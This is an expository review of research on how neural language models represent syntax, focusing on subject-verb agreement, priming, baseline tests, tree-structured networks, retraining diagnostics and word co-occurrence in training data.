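Scrambling the input provides a similar check on a network that can use word order. *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models* (Kodner and Gupta, 2020) uses both scrambling and an n-gram model to re-examine a test from *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations* (Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen, 2019).

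That test relies on priming, people's tendency to expect a sentence structure more strongly after encountering it. Prasad and colleagues further trained each of 75 LSTM language models on 20 sentences of one type. They then measured how much this lowered the model's surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the words) on 50 new sentences of the same type or a different one. They reasoned that if training on one structure lowered surprisal most for new sentences with that structure, the model must represent the structure in some way.

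The researchers generated seven types of sentences from templates. Five contained relative clauses, such as *the cake that the baker baked* or *the baker that baked the cake*, and two had similar words but joined two verbs with *and*. The researchers used different nouns and verbs in the training sentences and the corresponding test sentences, and added optional adjectives and adverbs to vary the word order. For all seven types, they found a larger effect when the training and test sentences were of the same type, and concluded that the models track abstract properties of sentences.

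Kodner and Gupta first repeated the test with n-gram models that used sequences of up to four words. These models can't represent a relative clause as a unit, but they still showed a larger effect within the same type for six of the seven types. Word sequences such as *that the*, which is common in one kind of relative clause and absent from another, may have been enough to produce this result.

The second baseline used the original LSTMs but scrambled the words of each additional training sentence, leaving the test sentences intact. The models again passed for six of the seven types. They may well have learned some syntax from their earlier training on normal text, but the scrambled sentences could not have indicated which structure would appear in the test, so the improvement must have come mainly from the words. The test sentences used different nouns and verbs, but the templates allowed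 mostly plausible combinations, so words in the same type of sentence may have been similar in meaning or use.

Both baselines had smaller effects than the original models, and the n-gram models' effects were about a tenth the size of the scrambled version's. Neither baseline reproduced the full pattern. When Kodner and Gupta separated the sentences with relative clauses from those with *and*, the n-gram models passed only after training on the sentences with *and*, and the scrambled version passed only after training on those with relative clauses. Kodner and Gupta suspect that word order and word similarity together account for the LSTMs' larger effect, but they didn't test the combination. The LSTMs may also have used syntax. The experiment shows that the original criterion could not determine whether they did, because it required a difference in the right direction but set no minimum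 size.

They suggest requiring models to beat such baselines by a clear margin and using grammatical but meaningless sentences to reduce the similarity between words. They also consider removing every shared word, even words like *the* and *that*, but note that this would severely limit which structures researchers can study.

*Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021), a later priming study, removed all shared words from its main test sentences, then put some back to measure their effect. Shared words greatly increased priming, and for two of the sentence types the largest increase came from function words, such as determiners, prepositions and auxiliary verbs. Prasad and colleagues had used different nouns and verbs in their two sets of sentences but had let the function words overlap, so some of the priming they measured may have come from those.

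## Testing four networks and finding the cause of a chance-level score

Lepori and colleagues asked whether a network learns agreement more reliably when it receives each sentence's structure as well as its words, and which kind of structure helps more. They trained four networks on natural sentences, then tested them on natural sentences and on the 400 generated by their grammar. The network that performed best on natural sentences with attractors did no better on the generated sentences than a guesser that ignores word order.

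### The four networks

The networks differ in whether they receive a constituency tree and whether they receive the head of each phrase, the word that the others in the phrase depend on.

The BiLSTM receives neither phrase structure nor heads and reads the words in order, in both directions. The dependency network receives only heads. It combines each word with the words that depend on it, so the vector it computes for *bakers* in *the bakers near the table* also reflects the rest of the phrase. The constituency network merges words and phrases two at a time, following the tree. It receives word vectors only at the bottom of the tree and a vector of zeros for each merged phrase. The fourth network, here called the head-word network, replaces those zeros with the vector for the phrase's head. For *the bakers near the table*, it receives the vector for *bakers* three times: for the word itself,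 for *the bakers*, and for the whole phrase.

The sentences came from the Wikipedia collection of Linzen and colleagues. Lepori and colleagues ran automatic parsers on about 1.3 million of them and discarded surplus singular examples until singular and plural examples were equally common, which left about 903,000. They trained on 81,300 sentences and used 904 to decide when to stop training. The test sets, drawn from the remainder, range from 50,000 sentences without attractors to 556 with four.

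The networks used GloVe word vectors, which other researchers had trained on Wikipedia and news text. The networks therefore started with a good deal of information about which words resemble each other. The vectors stayed fixed during training, which stopped after one to one and a half passes through the data. Lepori and colleagues trained each network three times from different random starting values and averaged the results.

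| Test sentences | BiLSTM | Dependency | Constituency | Head-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, no attractors | 96.4% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 97.2% |
| Natural, one attractor | 74.6% | 91.9% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
| Natural, two attractors | 59.7% | 89.7% | 87.1% | 82.0% |
| Natural, three attractors | 48.4% | 87.6% | 83.7% | 77.0% |
| Natural, four attractors | 41.0% | 87.0% | 80.8% | 73.1% |
| Generated | 96.0% | 73.8% | 97.6% | 97.3% |

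### Two networks with opposite weaknesses

Attractors occur in about 5% of cases in Wikipedia. Weighting the natural scores by that frequency gives 95.1% for the BiLSTM and 95.3% for the dependency network, so a random sample of natural sentences could not distinguish the two networks.

The dependency network handles attractors well because of its parse tree. In *The boys by the red truck kick the ball*, *boys* attaches directly to the verb, and *truck* belongs to a phrase below *boys*. Adding more nouns to that phrase doesn't move the subject further from the verb in the tree. The network still has to choose between *boys* and *ball*, and in natural text the words themselves usually show which is the subject. Generated sentences remove this clue, and the score falls to 73.8%, close to the order-blind baseline of 75%.

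The BiLSTM's 96.0% on generated sentences is weak evidence of success, because the recency heuristic would score 91 to 94%. The natural sentences with attractors are much more informative. The BiLSTM got three-quarters of the sentences with one attractor right, so it did not simply copy the nearest noun. Its answer seems to have depended on both the subject and the nouns after it, with each extra attractor making an error more likely. With four attractors, its accuracy was about four standard errors below 50%, so random guessing is an unlikely explanation.

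The 2016 LSTM classifier by Linzen and colleagues got more than 82% of sentences with four attractors right, so this is not a limitation of LSTMs in general. Lepori and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. They balanced singular and plural, so their network couldn't benefit from a bias toward the singular. They used 81,000 training sentences, compared with 121,000 in earlier work. Their network also received the words after the verb, from which it may have learned unreliable rules about objects. The smaller training set seems unlikely to explain a 40-point gap by itself, but they didn't separate the effects of the three.

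### Why the dependency network can't tell subject from object

The dependency network uses the child-sum design by Tai and colleagues. To compute the vector for a word *j*, it first adds up the hidden states of the words that depend on it, called its children:

h̃_j = Σ_{k ∈ C(j)} h_k.

C(j) is the set of children. In *The fern hates the singers*, the hidden verb has two children, so h̃ is h_fern + h_singers. *The singers hate the fern* gives h_singers + h_fern, which is the same vector.

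The memory cell also needs checking, because it treats each child separately:

c_j = i_j ⊙ u_j + Σ_{k ∈ C(j)} f_jk ⊙ c_k, where f_jk = σ(W x_j + U h_k + b).

The function σ maps every entry to a value between 0 and 1, and *W*, *U* and *b* are learned weights. Each child has its own forget gate, f_jk, so the network can keep more from one child than from another. But the gate depends only on the parent's word vector, x_j, and the child's state, h_k. When the verb is hidden, x_j doesn't help, so the gate can favour *singers* over *fern* based on the word itself but not its position.

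This is how the network can follow the co-occurrence heuristic. Suppose one entry of the cell is +1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one, and the network has learned a forget gate of 0.9 for people and 0.3 for plants. These numbers are invented, and the term i_j ⊙ u_j is left out for simplicity. For *The fern hates the singers*, the entry becomes

0.3 × (−1) + 0.9 × (+1) = +0.6,

and the network answers "plural", which is wrong. For *The singers hate the fern*, the sum is again +0.6, and the same answer is right. If both nouns are plural, the sum is +1.2 and the answer is right either way. Different gate values would change which sentences the network gets wrong, but they could never make it right on both members of a swapped pair.

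The constituency network's separate weights for the left and right parts of a phrase appear in its two forget gates:

f_j1 = σ(W x_j + U₁₁ h_j1 + U₁₂ h_j2 + b) and

f_j2 = σ(W x_j + U₂₁ h_j1 + U₂₂ h_j2 + b),

where 1 is the left part and 2 the right. Exchanging the parts changes both gates. Tai and colleagues give the example of a network that discards the left part of a sentence, a noun phrase, and preserves the right part, a verb phrase, because the verb phrase matters more to its task. Agreement requires the reverse. The network should keep the number of the subject on the left and discard that of the object on the right.

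In the trees from Lepori and colleagues' grammar, one rule is enough to find the subject's number. Each merged phrase takes the number of its left part, or of its right part if the left has none. When *the fern* merges with *near the teachers*, the result is singular because *fern* is on the left. When *near* merges with *the teachers*, the result is plural because a preposition has no number. At the top of the tree, the subject is on the left. This rule always selects the first noun in the sentence, so the constituency network's 97.6% score doesn't prove that it used the phrase structure for anything more than finding that noun.

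### Adding labels to the dependencies

A dependency parser normally also labels each link, for example as a subject or an object. Lepori and colleagues left the labels out and suggest that including them might overcome the network's limitation.

Kleenankandy and Abdul Nazeer (2020), in *An enhanced Tree-LSTM architecture for sentence semantic modeling using typed dependencies*, made this change to the same network for a different task. They used 47 types of link and gave each word an extra gate, *r*, that depends on the type of link to its parent:

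r = g(W z + b) and h = o ⊙ tanh(c ⊙ r).

The vector *z* identifies the type of link, *g* is a nonlinear function, and *o* is the output gate, which controls how much of the cell reaches the hidden state. A noun's hidden state now depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object. The parent's forget gate depends on that state, so it can take different values for subjects and objects.

The task was to rate how close two sentences are in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The original network gave *The turtle is following the fish* the same score, 4.48, when paired with an identical copy and when paired with *The fish is following the turtle*. With labels, the scores were 4.81 for the copy and 4.57 for the reversed sentence, so the network can represent the difference, but it has little effect on its scores. The overall correlation with human ratings rose only slightly, from 0.868 to 0.873.

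Labels would very probably raise the score on Lepori and colleagues' generated sentences too, but the result would be hard to interpret because a label that marks *fern* as the subject gives the network most of the answer. The network would only have to learn to copy the number of the noun with that label.

### Retraining as a diagnosis

A low score on a difficult test set can reflect a weakness in the model or a gap in its training data. To find out which, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose training the model further on a small number of examples from the difficult set, then testing it again on both that set and the original one.

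If the model now does well on both tests, its original training data probably lacked the relevant examples. If neither score changes, the model probably can't handle the problem. If accuracy on the original test falls, the new examples somehow conflict with the old ones, and the result needs a closer look.

Liu and colleagues found all three outcomes when they tried this on tests of inference and reading comprehension. In one inference test, the creators had added the words *and true is true* to the second sentence of each pair, and one model recovered more than 90% of its lost accuracy after 100 examples. Misspelled words remained difficult no matter how many examples the models received. On a test of numerical reasoning, one model recovered completely after 100 examples but got worse at the original task. It had almost certainly not learned arithmetic, because three simple rules are enough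 to answer more than 80% of that test. For instance, the second sentence contains *more than* or *less than* in 35% of the examples, and 95% of those have the same answer.

Lepori and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their four networks. They generated 500 new sentences from a variant of their grammar and trained each network on them for one pass. The table gives accuracy before and after this training.

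| Test sentences | BiLSTM | Dependency | Constituency | Head-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, no attractors | 96.4 → 88.8% | 95.5 → 94.9% | 97.3 → 98.1% | 97.2 → 97.2% |
| Natural, one attractor | 74.6 → 76.6% | 91.9 → 90.8% | 91.3 → 93.2% | 88.7 → 92.8% |
| Natural, two attractors | 59.7 → 78.5% | 89.7 → 87.9% | 87.1 → 88.1% | 82.0 → 87.6% |
| Natural, three attractors | 48.4 → 80.1% | 87.6 → 85.2% | 83.7 → 83.5% | 77.0 → 83.3% |
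| Natural, four attractors | 41.0 → 81.1% | 87.0 → 85.9% | 80.8 → 78.4% | 73.1 → 79.4% |
| Generated | 96.0 → 95.3% | 73.8 → 75.8% | 97.6 → 99.7% | 97.3 → 99.8% |

The dependency network's score on the generated sentences barely changed. Both scores are within sampling error of 75%, so there is no sign that it learned anything about which noun is the subject. The equations show something the scores alone could not, which is that training on more than 500 examples would not have helped, because the network's output is the same for both orders.

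The BiLSTM's accuracy with four attractors nearly doubled, to 81.1%, slightly above that of the constituency and head-word networks. Judging from the probabilities in the grammar, only about 30 of the 500 sentences had an attractor, and hardly any had more than one. Probably the network's hidden state already contained the subject's number, and retraining gave that information more influence on the answer. So few examples seem unlikely to have taught the network to track the subject past four nouns.

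Despite the improvement, accuracy fell by 7.6 points on sentences without attractors, which are by far the most common. With the same weighting as before, the BiLSTM's accuracy on natural text drops from 95.1% to 88.2%, so it makes more than twice as many errors. Lepori and colleagues suspect that retraining discouraged heuristics that usually give the right answer in simple sentences.

The network may also have replaced one heuristic with another. The subject is the first noun in all 500 sentences, so a network that came to rely more on the first noun would do better on sentences with attractors, and the number of attractors would matter less. It would also start to make errors on natural sentences that have another noun before the subject, with or without an attractor. The scores fit this description fairly well, since accuracy no longer falls as attractors are added. Testing the network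 on sentences like *By the protectors the trader by the teachers trades*, from Hobbs and McCoy's work, would help settle the question.

### The same treatment for BERT

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tried to stop BERT from using a related shortcut. Researchers had trained BERT on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It did well on new pairs from the same collection but tended to accept any second sentence whose words all appeared in the first. For example, it judged that *The actor saw the lawyer* follows from *The lawyer saw the actor*.

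Min and colleagues considered two explanations. Under the "Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis", BERT's original training had not given it the necessary syntactic information, so it would need many examples of each construction. Under the "Missed Connection Hypothesis", BERT had the information but didn't use it, because few pairs in MNLI show that inference depends on syntax. In that case, a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on others too.

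They made new pairs by swapping subject and object. For example, they turned *This small collection contains 16 El Grecos* into *16 El Grecos contain this small collection* and labelled the second sentence as not following from the first. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the 297,000 in the training set and trained BERT 15 times with each number. They tested it on HANS, a set of template-generated pairs that penalises the shortcut. The table gives accuracy on some of the pairs whose second sentence reuses words from the first, where guessing would score 50%.

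| Type of pair | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase, does not follow | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clause, does not follow | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Passive, does not follow | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Various constructions, does follow | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |

The gains on prepositional phrases and relative clauses support the idea of a missed connection, because the added pairs only demonstrated swapping. The passive is an exception, since even with 1,215 added pairs, BERT usually accepted that *The senators helped the managers* follows from *The senators were helped by the managers*. Min and colleagues think BERT may not have learned enough about passives for a small set of added pairs to help. As a control, they added pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels, which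 didn't help.

Like the BiLSTM, BERT lost accuracy on examples where the shortcut gives the right answer. But its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed at 84%, while the BiLSTM got worse on ordinary sentences. Differences in training may explain part of this. Min and colleagues mixed the new pairs into the full training set, so BERT's training still included ordinary examples, whereas Lepori and colleagues trained their networks only on generated sentences in the final stage.

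The number of examples also matters. BERT scored 53% on swapped sentences after training on 101 pairs and made no errors after training on 405. If Min and colleagues had stopped at 101, they might have concluded that BERT couldn't learn the distinction. Anyone who uses retraining to diagnose a model should therefore try several numbers of examples, as Min and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did.

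### Telling four causes of a low score apart

A network can fail a test that has no word cues because its architecture can't represent the distinction being tested, because it didn't learn it, because the sentences are too unfamiliar, or because it applies a wrong rule. The average score is rarely enough to tell which.

| Cause | Pattern in the scores | Best check |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture can't represent the distinction | At or below the order-blind baseline, and unchanged by retraining | Swap subject and object and compare the outputs |
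| The network didn't learn it | Low at first, but rising with suitable training | Retrain with several amounts of data and test on new constructions |
| The input is unfamiliar | Errors even where every strategy gives the same answer | Test equally strange sentences that require no choice |
| The network applies a wrong rule | Below 50% where the rule is wrong, high where it is right | Split the test set by what the rule predicts |

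An architectural limit is the easiest cause to establish. With the verb hidden, an order-blind network should give identical outputs, apart from rounding, for *The fern hates the singers* and *The singers hate the fern*. One pair with clearly different outputs is enough to show that the network can represent some difference in order. High accuracy on the retraining sentences is weaker evidence, because an order-blind network can memorise which answer goes with a particular collection of words unless the set includes both versions of every sentence.

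If the outputs do differ, the architecture isn't the obstacle, but the network may still not have learned to use the difference. Retraining can show whether suitable examples help, but it can't easily show whether the network learned something new or started using what it already had. Min and colleagues' best evidence on this point was that training on a few hundred examples of one construction improved performance on others. A tester could run a similar experiment on agreement by retraining on prepositional phrases and testing on relative clauses.

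Unfamiliar input should cause errors even when the subject and object have the same number and the network doesn't have to choose between them. Such errors would suggest that it has trouble with the words or the sentence as a whole. Lepori and colleagues' dependency network could have reached 73.8% by getting about 98% of these sentences right and guessing on the rest, or by getting about 74% right on both kinds. They report only the average. However, the other three networks used the same word vectors and training sentences and still scored at least 96% on the generated sentences, which makes unfamiliar input a less likely cause.

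Likewise, BERT receives the position of each word, so an inability to represent word order can't be why it scores near chance on nonce sentences.

Scores below 50% are the clearest sign of a wrong rule. Ignorance can't explain BERT's 19% on swapped sentences, because guessing would have done better. The tester must still check that the network isn't just favouring one answer. Lepori and colleagues describe balancing their natural sentences as a whole, not each test set separately. If most of the sentences with four attractors had plural subjects, a network that tended to answer "singular" could also score below 50%.

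On a balanced test set, a wrong rule such as preferring people to plants as subjects can produce a chance-level average, so the tester has to score sentences like *The fern hates the singers* separately. A dependency network follows such a rule both because its architecture prevents it from finding the subject by position and because the training text supplies another rule.

### Whether constituency matters more than dependency

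Lepori and colleagues' natural test sets don't support their conclusion that constituency structure is more important than dependency structure, at least for agreement. The dependency network beat the constituency network on every set with attractors, by 6.2 points when there were four, and was only 1.8 points behind when there were none. The conclusion depends on the generated sentences, where the dependency network lacked the information it needed.

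In a constituency tree, the object forms a phrase with the verb, and the subject stays outside, as in [*the fern* [*hates* *the singers*]]. This grouping separates subject from object even without labels or word order. A dependency tree attaches both nouns to the verb, so it needs labels or word order to tell them apart. The study therefore shows that an unlabelled constituency tree distinguishes subject from object in a way that an unlabelled, unordered dependency tree can't. But dependency parses normally have labels, and the words in a sentence always have an order. The simplest fix would be to use that order by adding up the words to the left and right of the verb separately.

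The transformer in *Dependency Transformer Grammars* (Zhao, Lou and Tu, 2024) generates a sentence together with the steps for building its dependency tree, and these steps record the direction of each dependency. LEFTARC attaches a word to a head on its right, and RIGHTARC attaches a word to a head on its left. An English subject is usually attached by LEFTARC and an object by RIGHTARC, so the model can distinguish them without labels.

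This model scored 83.9% on the tests from *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*. An ordinary transformer scored 76.6%, and three models with constituency trees scored between 80.2% and 82.5%. On BLiMP, this model scored 76.1%, and the constituency models scored between 73.5% and 75.6%. The differences are small, and the researchers took several of the constituency results from earlier papers. Still, these results don't support a general advantage for constituency.

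How a model uses the tree can matter more than the type of tree. In *GiLT*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) left the text unchanged and used a word's place in the dependency structure to adjust how much attention it receives from other words. They compared this model with several others on most of the tests from *A Systematic Assessment*, where their ordinary transformer scored 72.1%.

| How the tree enters the model | Constituency | Dependency |
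|---|---|---|
| As extra steps in the text, with restricted attention | 79.6% | 81.2% |
| As an adjustment to attention, with no extra steps | 74.6% | 72.3% |

Dependency trees score higher in the top row and constituency trees in the bottom row, but the rows differ more than the columns do. The two models in the bottom row don't use exactly the same method, so even this comparison isn't entirely fair. When Huang and colleagues replaced the dependency trees with graphs of semantic relations, such as who performs an action, the score rose as high as 79.7%.

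Lepori and colleagues' tree-based networks also had an advantage over the BiLSTM, because a parser had already identified which nouns belong inside the subject's phrase. The BiLSTM had to identify them from plain text. Comparing the two therefore measures how much a ready-made parse helps, but not how easily a network could learn to produce one.

That value may be smaller in larger models. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) inserted the brackets of constituency trees into the training text of transformers. In models with 100 million parameters, trained on news articles, this raised the BLiMP score from 70.8% to 81.0%. Shuffling the brackets lowered it to 67.8%, so the gain depended on their placement. In models with a billion parameters, trained on about 100 billion tokens of more varied text, brackets raised the score only from 79.7%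 to 81.8%.

Brackets also make the text longer, so the model does more computation per sentence. Wang and colleagues therefore trained other models with meaningless pause tokens between the words. On 11 general language tasks, the best billion-parameter model with brackets averaged 55.9% and the best one with pauses averaged 55.8%. The models with brackets still scored slightly higher on the syntactic tests.

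Lepori and colleagues also mention the possibility of letting a network discover its own structure. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) compares three models that do this. The one that builds constituency trees did better on minimal pairs than the two that build dependency structures, and better than ordinary transformers. This is some evidence that constituency structure helps even when no parser supplies it. But the two dependency models learned by filling in hidden words, and the constituency model also builds its structure by a different method, so the type of tree may not explain the difference.

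## Varying word co-occurrence in the training data

The dependency network in Lepori and colleagues' study relied on word co-occurrence because it couldn't distinguish subjects from objects. A network that does represent word order might use co-occurrence to learn syntax. If its training data often mentions dogs barking but never couches barking, it can infer that the verb in *the dog on the couch barks* goes with *dog*, although *couch* is closer. After many such sentences, it may learn which position the verb's subject occupies and apply this to nouns and verbs that never appeared together in training. Hobbs and McCoy call this hypothesis collocational bootstrapping.

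Co-occurrence can therefore help a network learn a rule or take the place of one. A test set without word cues can show whether a trained network has a rule, but not how the network acquired it. The experiment by Bernardy and Lappin doesn't show this either, because replacing words with grammatical labels changes much more than which words occur together. Generating the training set from a grammar allows an experiment that changes only the word pairings.

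### Training sentences that fit several rules

To measure what a cue contributes, the training set must contain no direct evidence for the correct rule. McCoy, Frank and Linzen built such a set in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, where the task was to turn statements into questions. *My walrus can giggle* becomes *Can my walrus giggle?* whether a network moves the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb. The two rules give different results for *My walrus that will eat can giggle*, where moving the first auxiliary produces *Will my walrus that eat can giggle?*

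The researchers left questions of this second kind out of the training set. The networks were, however, trained to copy statements with a relative clause on the subject, so they had been exposed to such subjects. One version of the language used auxiliaries like *can* and *will*, which have the same form for singular and plural subjects. The other used *do*, *does* and their negatives, which agree with the subject.

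They trained 100 networks of each of six types on each version, 1,200 in all, and checked which auxiliary each network put first in its questions. For the version with agreement, they used only test sentences in which both auxiliaries agreed with the main subject, so that agreement alone couldn't reveal the answer. All six types chose the main verb's auxiliary more often after training with agreement, but only the gated recurrent network (a relative of the LSTM) with attention strongly preferred it. Most LSTMs with attention usually moved the first auxiliary, but one moved the main verb's auxiliary almost every time. A study with only a few runs per type could easily have missed this variation.

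Agreement had given the networks indirect evidence about how to form questions. Hobbs and McCoy use the same design, but agreement is now the rule the networks have to learn, and word co-occurrence is the indirect evidence.

### Making the subject more or less predictable

Hobbs and McCoy's training sentences contain a subject, a verb without an object and up to two prepositional phrases:

- *the singer sings*
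- *the singer by the dancer sings*
- *by the dancer the singer sings*
- *by the swimmer the singer by the dancer sings*

In the training data, the nouns in each sentence are either all singular or all plural. The verb therefore has the same form whether it agrees with the subject, the nearest noun or the first noun, so the data fit all three rules.

Each of the 40 verbs has a ranked list of possible subjects, made up of the 30 nouns not held back for testing. The program picks a verb at random, then picks its subject with probability

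P(subject of rank *r*) = *K*/*r*^α,

where *K* makes the 30 probabilities sum to 1. The larger α is, the more the top-ranked subjects dominate. Nouns in prepositional phrases come from the same list of 30, but with equal probability.

Each noun ranks first on one verb's list and has a different rank on each of the others, so all nouns are equally common as subjects overall. No noun is a typical subject of verbs in general, as *players* is in natural text, so the only co-occurrence shortcut a model can use is a noun's association with a particular verb.

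For α = 1.4, the sum of 1/*r*^1.4 over the 30 ranks is about 2.468. The top subject's share is 1/2.468, or 40.5%, and the top three subjects together have (1 + 0.379 + 0.215)/2.468, or 64.6%. The table compares these shares with those at the two ends of the main range.

| α | Most common subject | Second | Third | Top three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 1.4 | 40.5% | 15.4% | 8.7% | 64.6% |
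| 3 | 83.2% | 10.4% | 3.1% | 96.7% |

Each noun has a 1/30 probability of filling a given prepositional phrase, whatever its rank. At α = 1.4, a verb's top-ranked noun is therefore 12 times as likely to be its subject as to fill a given prepositional phrase. At α = 3 it is 25 times as likely, and at α = 0 the two are equally likely.

The researchers tested every value of α from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, plus an extreme case in which each verb has only one subject. For each value, they ran the experiment ten times, each time with new random starting weights and a new set of 12,000 different sentences, 80% of them for training. The models were two-layer transformers with about 1.6 million parameters, trained to predict the next word. They received each word as a single unit, so they could not use the similar spelling of *singer* and *sings*.

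### Four tests with different demands

The four test sets each contain 1,000 minimal pairs with a prepositional phrase on each side of the subject, as in *By the protectors the trader by the teachers trades/trade*. The sets differ in whether the nouns appeared with the verb in training and whether the nouns in the prepositional phrases match the subject in number.

A network that follows the first noun, the nearest noun or the majority of the nouns gets every matching sentence right and every mismatching sentence wrong, because both other nouns in a mismatching sentence differ from the subject.

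| Nouns seen with this verb? | Other nouns match the subject? | Low α | α near 1.4 | High α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| No | Yes | High | High, starting to fall | Lower |
| Yes | No | Poor | High | Approaching 100% |
| No | No | Poor | Near 100% | Poor |

When α is low, the networks fail on sentences whose nouns differ in number because training did not teach them to rely on the subject over the other nouns. All the nouns in a training sentence have the same number, and at α = 0 the subject predicts the verb no better than the others do. The networks still learn which nouns and verbs are singular because each noun appears with many verbs, so they handle unseen noun-verb pairs correctly when all the nouns in the sentence have the same number.

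When α is high, a network can predict the verb very well from the subject noun alone. It therefore learns to use the noun in the right position, and it handles mismatches with familiar pairs. But it can do this by memorising which verb goes with which noun, without treating singular nouns as a class. The training set has about 120 sentences for each verb form. At α = 3, the top-ranked subject appears in roughly 100 of them, and the 25 lowest-ranked subjects together appear in fewer than two.

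At α = 1.4, the top subject appears in about 49 of the 120 sentences, and the 25 lowest-ranked subjects together appear in about 30. The common pairs occur often enough to show which noun matters, while the variety among the rare pairs discourages memorisation. Networks trained at this level were almost perfect even on mismatches with unseen pairs.

In earlier experiments, Rebecca Gómez (2002) and Luca Onnis and colleagues (2004) showed people three-part strings in which the first element determined the third. People learned this dependency more easily when the middle element varied more. Hobbs and McCoy instead vary how the dependent words are paired, and their results show that there can be too much of this kind of variety.

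### Learning from a cue or relying on it

A network may score high on mismatches with seen pairs because it finds the subject by its position, or because it has memorized that *trader* goes with *trades*. The test with mismatches and unseen pairs distinguishes these explanations. None of its three nouns appeared with the verb in training, so memorized pairings can't favour the right one. If success on this test still depends on the pairings in the training data, those pairings must have helped the network learn something it can apply to unseen pairs.

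The networks trained at α = 1.4 meet that description, whereas those trained at α = 3 rely on the pairings themselves. The two groups would look much the same on sentences with familiar pairs. A network that learned agreement through co-occurrence could likewise score well on Lepori and colleagues' generated sentences.

So removing the pairings from training text may not help unless the text provides other evidence. The 500 sentences that Lepori and colleagues used for retraining had no favoured pairings either, but their nouns often differed in number, so the verb form showed which noun was the subject.

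The successful networks may still have learned something simpler than phrase structure. In all four training patterns, the subject is the only noun that doesn't follow a preposition and *the*. A network could find it by checking the two words before each noun. In the test sentences, the subject is also always the fifth word. Sentences with relative clauses would be a harder test, but the training data contain none, so a failure on them would be difficult to interpret.

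Training sets with a high α also contain more long sentences. All 12,000 sentences must be different, and the shortest pattern, *the singer sings*, can supply up to 2,400 of them at α = 0 but only 80 when each verb has one subject. This difference in length probably doesn't explain the peak near 1.4.

### How predictable subjects are in speech to children

Hobbs and McCoy then asked whether the speech children hear has a suitable level of variety. They took 4.7 million English utterances from CHILDES, a public collection of transcribed conversations with children, covering ages from birth to eight. Mothers produced 59% of the utterances and investigators 32%. An automatic parser found 2.8 million subject-verb pairs in these utterances.

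For each of the 100 most common verbs, the researchers ranked the subjects by frequency and calculated each subject's share. They averaged the shares at each rank and found that the curve with α = 1.43 fit best, close to the 1.4 at which the networks did best. The value generally fell as children got older, from 1.46 in the first year of life to 1.23 at age six.

The match is less informative than it looks because the same α gives different shares when the number of possible subjects changes. With 30 subjects and α = 1.4, the top three have 65%, but with several thousand subjects they would have only a little over half.

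Pronouns are a more serious problem. The researchers don't describe removing them, and an average of more than one subject for every two utterances would be surprisingly high for conversation if pronouns were excluded. If *you* and *I* are the most common subjects of most verbs, each verb can have a steep curve even though the verbs share the same most common subjects. In the artificial language, the pairings are useful because each verb has a different most common subject. A better measure would compare how often a noun is the subject of one verb with how often it is the subject of verbs in general.

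Hobbs and McCoy warn against drawing strong conclusions from the two numbers. Their sentences probably have too many prepositional phrases before the verb and far too few words. Real speech contains some sentences that directly show which noun the verb agrees with, but also agreement errors that point to the wrong rule. Many English verbs, including nearly all past-tense forms, don't show number at all. Children also hear intonation and can see what people are talking about, while the networks received only text.

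They also note that children, and networks trained on speech to children, still make agreement errors after attractors, so a favourable α can't be enough by itself. The experiment can't separate co-occurrence from meaning, because related words tend to appear together. It shows that a learner could acquire agreement this way, but not whether children do.

### Word pairings and nested clauses

Natural language contains other evidence for the subject rule, such as clauses nested inside other clauses. In *the keys that unlock the cabinet are here*, the relative clause separates the subject from its verb. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) varied how often such sentences appear in artificial training data. As in Hobbs and McCoy's experiment, the training sentences fitted both the subject rule and the nearest-noun rule.

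When only 5% of the sentences had nested clauses, most of the 50 transformers scored below chance on new sentences with an attractor in a prepositional phrase, which suggests that they followed the nearest noun. As the share rose to 50%, most of them learned the subject rule. The words came from a grammar without favoured pairings, so the low scores at 5% fit Hobbs and McCoy's result at α = 0. But Hobbs and McCoy's networks at α = 1.4 never saw a nested clause, so word pairings can apparently have some of the same effect as nested clauses.

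Qin and colleagues found that the number of different sentence structures also matters. In their question-formation experiment, networks trained on copied statements with fewer than five structures among them applied the correct rule only to structures they had seen. This resembles the failure on unseen word pairs at high α. With between five and 20 structures, training was unstable, with accuracy on new sentences rising and falling. With at least 50, the networks reliably learned the general rule.

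Venant and Suzuki (2025), in *On the relative impact of categorical and semantic information*, tested both kinds of evidence in one experiment. Their models receive only sentences and must infer the phrase structure. In *the student who questions the professor caused a problem*, the last five words could be a sentence on their own, so a model might wrongly group them together. In *the student who eats a cookie passed the test*, the last five words are *a cookie passed the test*. Cookies don't take tests, so a model that has learned which nouns go with which verbs could use that to avoid the wrong grouping.

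The researchers wrote four French grammars, with and without selectional restrictions and with and without repeated nesting in the middle of a sentence, as in *the article that the journalist who seeks success writes*. Without such nesting, a grammar that only adds material at one end of the sentence can generate the same strings, so a model has less need to build the intended phrases.

Selectional restrictions make a grammar much larger. In Lepori and colleagues' grammar, the rule S → DetP_sg VP_sg applies before the grammar has chosen the noun or the verb. To make ferns unlikely to hate anyone, a builder would have to include the words in the symbols:

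S → DetP_fern VP_hates [low probability]

S → DetP_singer VP_hates [higher probability]

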